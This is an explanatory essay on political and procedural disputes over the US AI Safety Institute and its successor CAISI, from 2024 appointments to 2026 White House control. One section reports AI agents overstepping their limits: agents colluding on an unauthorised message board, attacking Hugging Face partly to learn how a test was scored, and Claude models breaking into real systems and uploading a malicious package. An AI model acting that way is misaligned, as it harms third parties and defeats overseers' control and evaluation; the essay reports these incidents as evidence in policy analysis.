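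The complaint about process has the best evidence, at least for the grants. Vaughan described the plan on the record, gave dates, and spoke for a committee whose leaders from both parties had signed the letter. NIST did not deny it. To prove a similar complaint about Christiano's appointment, a critic would need hiring records showing that officials had skipped a required step or passed over better candidates. VentureBeat had only an anonymous claim that he was hired quickly and secretly. A secretary may also choose a senior official personally without breaking any rule.

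Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies at the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that the executive order had given NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He wrote on X that a quick hire should be celebrated because the order's deadlines required one. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since an agency known for careful measurement now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped that Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove away the agency's best scientists. His view is persuasive because it separates Christiano's fitness for the job from the question of whether anyone yet knew how to do it properly.

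### Whether the risks were speculative

Kaushik could reasonably call many of these risks hypothetical in early 2024, but one of them had become real by July 2026. That month, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

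Anthropic (2026) described four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.

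METR grew out of Christiano's testing project, so a sceptic might discount its account. Anthropic had less reason to exaggerate, because its report described failures of its own models and tests.

These incidents show that the institute was right to measure hacking ability in 2024. They also make it harder to dismiss the idea that agents might do serious damage without anyone intending it. They are not evidence about biological weapons or about extinction, which would require AI to do far more than break into computer systems.

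The critics were also partly right. VentureBeat had listed traditional cybersecurity among the measurable risks they wanted the government to take more seriously. The break-ins happened during safety tests, nearly three years after the House committee warned in 2023 that methods for testing AI were immature. Some happened because the testers had made a basic mistake with a network connection.

### The dismissal of April 2026

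The office, by then called CAISI, had another dispute over an appointment in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director. Burns was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days on the Job* (2026).

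The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter quarrel with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) explained that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Even so, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model.

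The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction, and it thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the reason was obvious. He wrote that Burns had lost the job "because of his association with Anthropic", after giving up valuable company stock and moving across the country to take it. Ball was inferring this, but it matches what the Post's sources said.

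None of these accounts mentions effective altruism or Burns's views on the dangers of AI, but two of the older objections reappeared in a different form. The first was an ordinary conflict of interest, because a director who had just left Anthropic would have had to judge its models. By Ball's account, Burns had already dealt with the financial part, but the officials were reportedly worried that the company was out of favour with the president, which selling stock could not fix. The second was about process. One of the Post's sources said that nobody had briefed some senior White House figures on the choice in advance, while in 2024 it was NIST's own staff who were said to have not been told.

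His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had since spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

By November the main worry about the centre's independence was the White House. Some critics feared that political officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the 2023 letter, has called for a law making the centre a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk's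 *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

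## The charge that the institute carried a left-wing political agenda

Critics of Christiano's appointment feared that the institute would neglect bias and misinformation. Some Republicans had nearly the opposite complaint, that the Biden administration was using AI safety to press left-wing ideas about race, speech and the climate on technology companies. Most of them aimed this charge at Executive Order 14110 or AI products, but Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, extended it to the institute.

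### Who attacked what

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise to repeal the order, on the grounds that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the development of AI. That passage does not mention the institute. But the newspaper, like many others, attributed the institute's creation to the order, so readers could easily take an attack on the order as an attack on the institute too.

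No prominent Republican appears to have called the institute itself "woke" before January 2025. Elon Musk used the word for AI products, in a meme that labelled OpenAI and Google's Gemini "racist" and "woke", according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Washington Times in November 2024 that he expected Republicans to resist "woke AI", meaning technology policy that gave priority to diversity, equity and inclusion. That month Dean Ball wrote that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as "a progressive cultural cause" or another attempt at censorship by big technology companies, Bloomberg Government reported. The institute, with "safety" in its name, was likely to attract the same suspicion.

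Cruz attacked the institute on July 31, 2024, when his committee considered a bill to establish it in law. According to MeriTalk, he called it a "radical AI Safety Institute" and said that White House political officials and people from big technology companies ran it. His description of its leadership was partly true, since Kelly had come from the White House and Christiano had once worked at OpenAI, but other leaders, such as Elham Tabassi, were longtime NIST scientists. Cruz also criticised NIST for guidance that listed misinformation, environmental damage and the "amplification and exacerbation" of historical and social biases among the risks of AI.

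### Two guidance documents

Cruz was quoting NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile to distinguish it from the general framework of 2023. Biden had asked for this voluntary guide in his order. It defines 12 risks. The first is help making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and others include cyberattacks, leaks of private data and sexual abuse imagery. The entry on bias covers discrimination and also models that work less well in some languages.

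Cruz had a better case on misinformation. NIST's definition of this risk covers organised disinformation campaigns and also any content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction", so applying it requires someone to decide what counts as fact. Cruz believed that another federal agency had used concern about misinformation to censor Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic, so he had reason to distrust even voluntary advice.

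However, NIST named its AI Innovation Lab as the contact for the Profile. The institute's own guidance, published the same day, was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft known as AI 800-1. It concerns people who deliberately use powerful models to build weapons, attack computer systems, deceive others or make sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It advises developers to anticipate such misuse, protect their models from theft and measure the danger before release. The institute states that the draft "does not address" bias, discrimination or hallucination, the tendency of models to present false information as true. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced a second draft, open for comment until March 2025, and describes the same focus on public safety and national security.

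Cruz regarded some of these dangers as real. In his prepared remarks, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* (Senate Commerce Committee), he named cybersecurity weaknesses as a risk worth guarding against now. He also promoted the Take It Down Act, his bill against fake explicit images of real people. AI 800-1 covers both subjects, so he agreed with the institute's guidance more than his attack suggested.

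But the institute was more closely tied to the Profile than this comparison implies. NIST lists Tabassi, the institute's chief technology officer, as a contributor to the Profile. On the day of Cruz's speech, Kelly told CSIS that "we released" the Profile, and said that the institute's consortium had a task force working on its adoption. AI 800-1 also advises developers to manage bias, and refers them to the Profile and to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint calls for AI systems "designed in an equitable way" and for equity assessments, ideas many Republicans objected to. The sentence in AI 800-1 is the clearest link between the institute's own guidance and the agenda Cruz described, but the rest of the document is about other things.

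Deciding which harms count as safety problems is a judgement about values that measurement cannot settle, so some of the institute's defenders were not quite right either when they presented its work as simply technical. In TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), the director said that she and her colleagues took "a really broad view of AI safety". She included harm to privacy and from synthetic content, such as fake images, as well as threats to national security and public safety. When the Department of Commerce released the institute's strategic vision in May 2024, it said it wanted the rules for AI to come from societies that "uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

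But a judgement about values need not be left-wing. Kelly did not mention racial bias or the climate when TIME asked her what safety meant. She called the science of AI safety "a fundamentally bipartisan issue", and said senators from both parties had told her the institute should have received $100 million instead of $10 million.

### The Senate bill

Cruz opposed the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, which would have given the institute the authorization it lacked. As introduced in April 2024, the bill would have required the institute to research ways of measuring AI systems, test their abilities and write voluntary standards. Staff would have assessed a system's effects using public information and whatever companies chose to share. The bill would also have doubled the number of technical experts NIST could hire under a special pay authority, from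 15 to 30.

Four Republicans sponsored the bill: Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds. Blackburn was pleased that it would require a search for regulations that held back AI and strengthen the American position in international standards bodies. Rounds told Bloomberg Government in December that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services to the rest of the government.

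Cruz proposed one amendment to delete the section of the bill that established the institute and another to stop the president from regulating or overseeing the AI industry without an act of Congress. Both failed, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), and the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) approved the bill by voice vote.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair, defended the institute as a body that was already developing voluntary guidelines and tests. Her colleague John Hickenlooper argued that it could do this without the country losing its lead in AI. Both senators answered the complaint about heavy regulation but not the complaint about bias. On bias, the committee gave way to Cruz by adopting one of his amendments.

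Under the amendment, the White House science office would have had seven days to prohibit every federal agency from requiring or encouraging any of 13 ideas. MeriTalk mentioned two, that one race or sex is inherently superior and that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. No NIST guidance on AI was likely to say either. The last four items on the list would have mattered much more. Agencies could no longer have advised developers to:

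- design AI systems to prevent disparate impacts, which are worse results for one group whether or not anyone intended them;
- change training data for that purpose;
- assess such impacts before releasing a system.

Nor could they have encouraged officials to check whether training data matched an agency's own view of bias or misinformation.

The bill meant to make the institute permanent would have restricted older and less controversial work elsewhere in NIST. The agency could probably have continued its long-running studies of bias in facial recognition, but would have struggled to recommend better training data as the remedy. It might also have had to withdraw parts of the Generative AI Profile.

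Cantwell sent the amended bill to the full Senate on December 18, 2024, days before the session ended. It was placed on the calendar but did not advance, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). By then the bill also provided for a charitable foundation for NIST, like the one the Federation of American Scientists had proposed. Supporters tried again in February 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a section on the institute's successor.

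### Regulatory capture

In prepared remarks that do not name the institute, Cruz explained why he thought big technology companies wanted an office like it. He argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerated the dangers of their own products, although the existential dangers were "all theoretical". He said their companies then placed former employees in Congress and the executive branch, where they wrote rules for AI. When the government created a new bureaucracy, he said, the companies applauded because the rules would protect them from smaller competitors. He expected innovation to move to China as a result.

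Some of the facts fit this account. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week. The institute also did employ people from the industry. The version of the bill sent to the Senate addressed a related worry. It would have required fellows and contractors working on AI under the act to certify that they were not performing inherently governmental functions, and inspectors general to report each year on who paid these workers.

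Cruz's argument is weak where it infers that large companies' influence over the institute protected them from smaller rivals. Large companies benefit from regulation when small rivals cannot afford to comply, but the institute had no power to make anyone comply. The original bill also called for standards adapted to a company's size. Cruz could have replied that voluntary guidance becomes hard to avoid once banks and government buyers demand it, as Kelly hoped they would. A start-up might then struggle to pay for the recommended tests. That fear was reasonable, but Cruz gave no example of a company the institute had harmed.

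Cruz's two charges are also hard to reconcile, because companies that wrote the rules to suit themselves would have had little reason to make them radical. He answered that both sides gained, since officials would acquire power over information and large companies would escape competition.

### The letter about foreign influence

In a letter of November 21, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz told Attorney General Merrick Garland that European governments were trying to regulate AI inside the United States. He focused on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit that was about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. American law requires people who do political work in the country for a foreign principal to register and disclose their activities. Cruz said GovAI had lobbied in Washington and should have registered.

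He linked GovAI to the American institute because it belonged to the consortium and "seems to have helped shape" AI 800-1, which cites GovAI's work several times. Citations are poor evidence of foreign control, because any guidance on a new science will cite the researchers who work on it. GovAI was also open about its interest. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, gave the institute GovAI's comments on the draft and stated on the first page that the group was based in Oxford.

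Cruz pointed to GovAI's foreign directors and its joint research with the British institute, but he cited no instruction or payment from the British government. He treated GovAI itself as a foreign principal, so the legal question may not have depended on government instruction or payment, but his larger claim that European governments were steering American policy did. *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy* (Coulter, 2024) quotes a GovAI spokesperson who called the group "a strictly independent organisation" and reports that the spokesperson said it would cooperate with the authorities if required.

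The letter's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Cruz wrote that the administration had not given Congress the April 2024 US-UK agreement on testing AI models. Congress had a fair claim to see the agreement, since the institute was using public money to carry it out.

### A measurement agency as a political prize

Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, saw a danger that did not depend on the institute's politics. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (McBride, 2024) argues that NIST earned trust by developing measurement methods and leaving others to draw conclusions. If it began to evaluate particular AI systems, companies and political groups would have a reason to influence the results, and NIST could then lose its reputation for neutrality in all its other work.

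As evidence that this had already begun, McBride cited the thinly sourced reports of a staff revolt over Christiano. He also quoted Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, who complained that the order had made NIST worry about "fantasy scenarios". Her remark supports him better than the reported revolt does. Cruz, however, objected to NIST's work on bias and misinformation, so NIST could not have satisfied both him and Bender by changing its list of risks.

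McBride still thought NIST was probably a good home for the institute. Kelly would have resisted McBride's distinction between measuring and judging, because she believed testing, research and guidance had to inform one another. Her argument is persuasive in a field this young, where nobody can tell whether a test works without trying it on real models, but it does not remove the incentive McBride identified.

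### The new mandate of 2025

After Trump returned to office, his administration began to change the institute's priorities. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* (2025) cites a WIRED report from early 2025 that staff had been told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated. The instructions also encouraged "America First" work, such as testing tools that could strengthen the country's global position in AI. The 2024 Republican platform had called for AI rooted in "Free Speech and Human Flourishing", and one researcher who had worked with the institute asked, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?"

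When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that officials had long used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. This was wrong about the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone and whose published tests covered subjects such as hacking and biology. Lutnick kept national security as the new centre's main purpose.

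The centre also kept much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangerous abilities, and took on assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Capacity's list of its duties does not include privacy or synthetic content, which Kelly had counted as part of safety. Ball had predicted in November 2024 that a Republican administration would have more political room than a Democratic one for focused work on major AI risks. The change partly supports his prediction, since security testing continued after the administration dropped the word "safety" and the broader list of harms. The suspicion that the office served big companies also persisted. A commentary in Tech Policy Press presented the June change as part of a period in which the technology industry was benefiting from the new administration.

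In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from NIST's risk framework. The R Street Institute noted that "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in that framework. The Generative AI Profile does discuss misinformation and environmental damage, so the plan may have meant that document. The recommendation therefore concerned NIST's broader guidance and is poor evidence that the institute's own work had been partisan.

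Trump also signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which again applied "woke" to AI products. Companies that sold language models to the government would have to follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". R Street, which generally liked the Action Plan, objected that nobody had defined ideological bias and that each administration could define it differently. It acknowledged that neither measure directly regulated how companies built their models, and it thought a conflict with the First Amendment was unlikely.

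This order is in some tension with Cruz's amendment of the year before. Cruz wanted to stop agencies from encouraging reviews of training data against their own ideas of bias, but an official who has to decide whether a model is ideologically neutral must make a very similar judgement about its answers.

### White House control in 2026

Cruz's complaint that White House political officials ran the institute applies better to the centre that succeeded it. After pushing out Collin Burns as director, the White House asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to the two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments of leading models.

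There are practical arguments for a closer tie. Some observers hoped it would bring the office more money. The centre also depends on intelligence and defence agencies, which are more likely to cooperate quickly when the president's staff ask. An elected president has a legitimate interest in how the government responds to a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

But the informal arrangement makes it harder to rule out the political interference that critics feared. It may leave no record of who asked for a change to a finding, and outsiders cannot check assessments they never see. The practical arguments justify letting the White House set priorities and coordinate agencies, but not control the results. McBride had expected interest groups to compete for influence over NIST's evaluations, but the White House was better placed than any of them to exert it.
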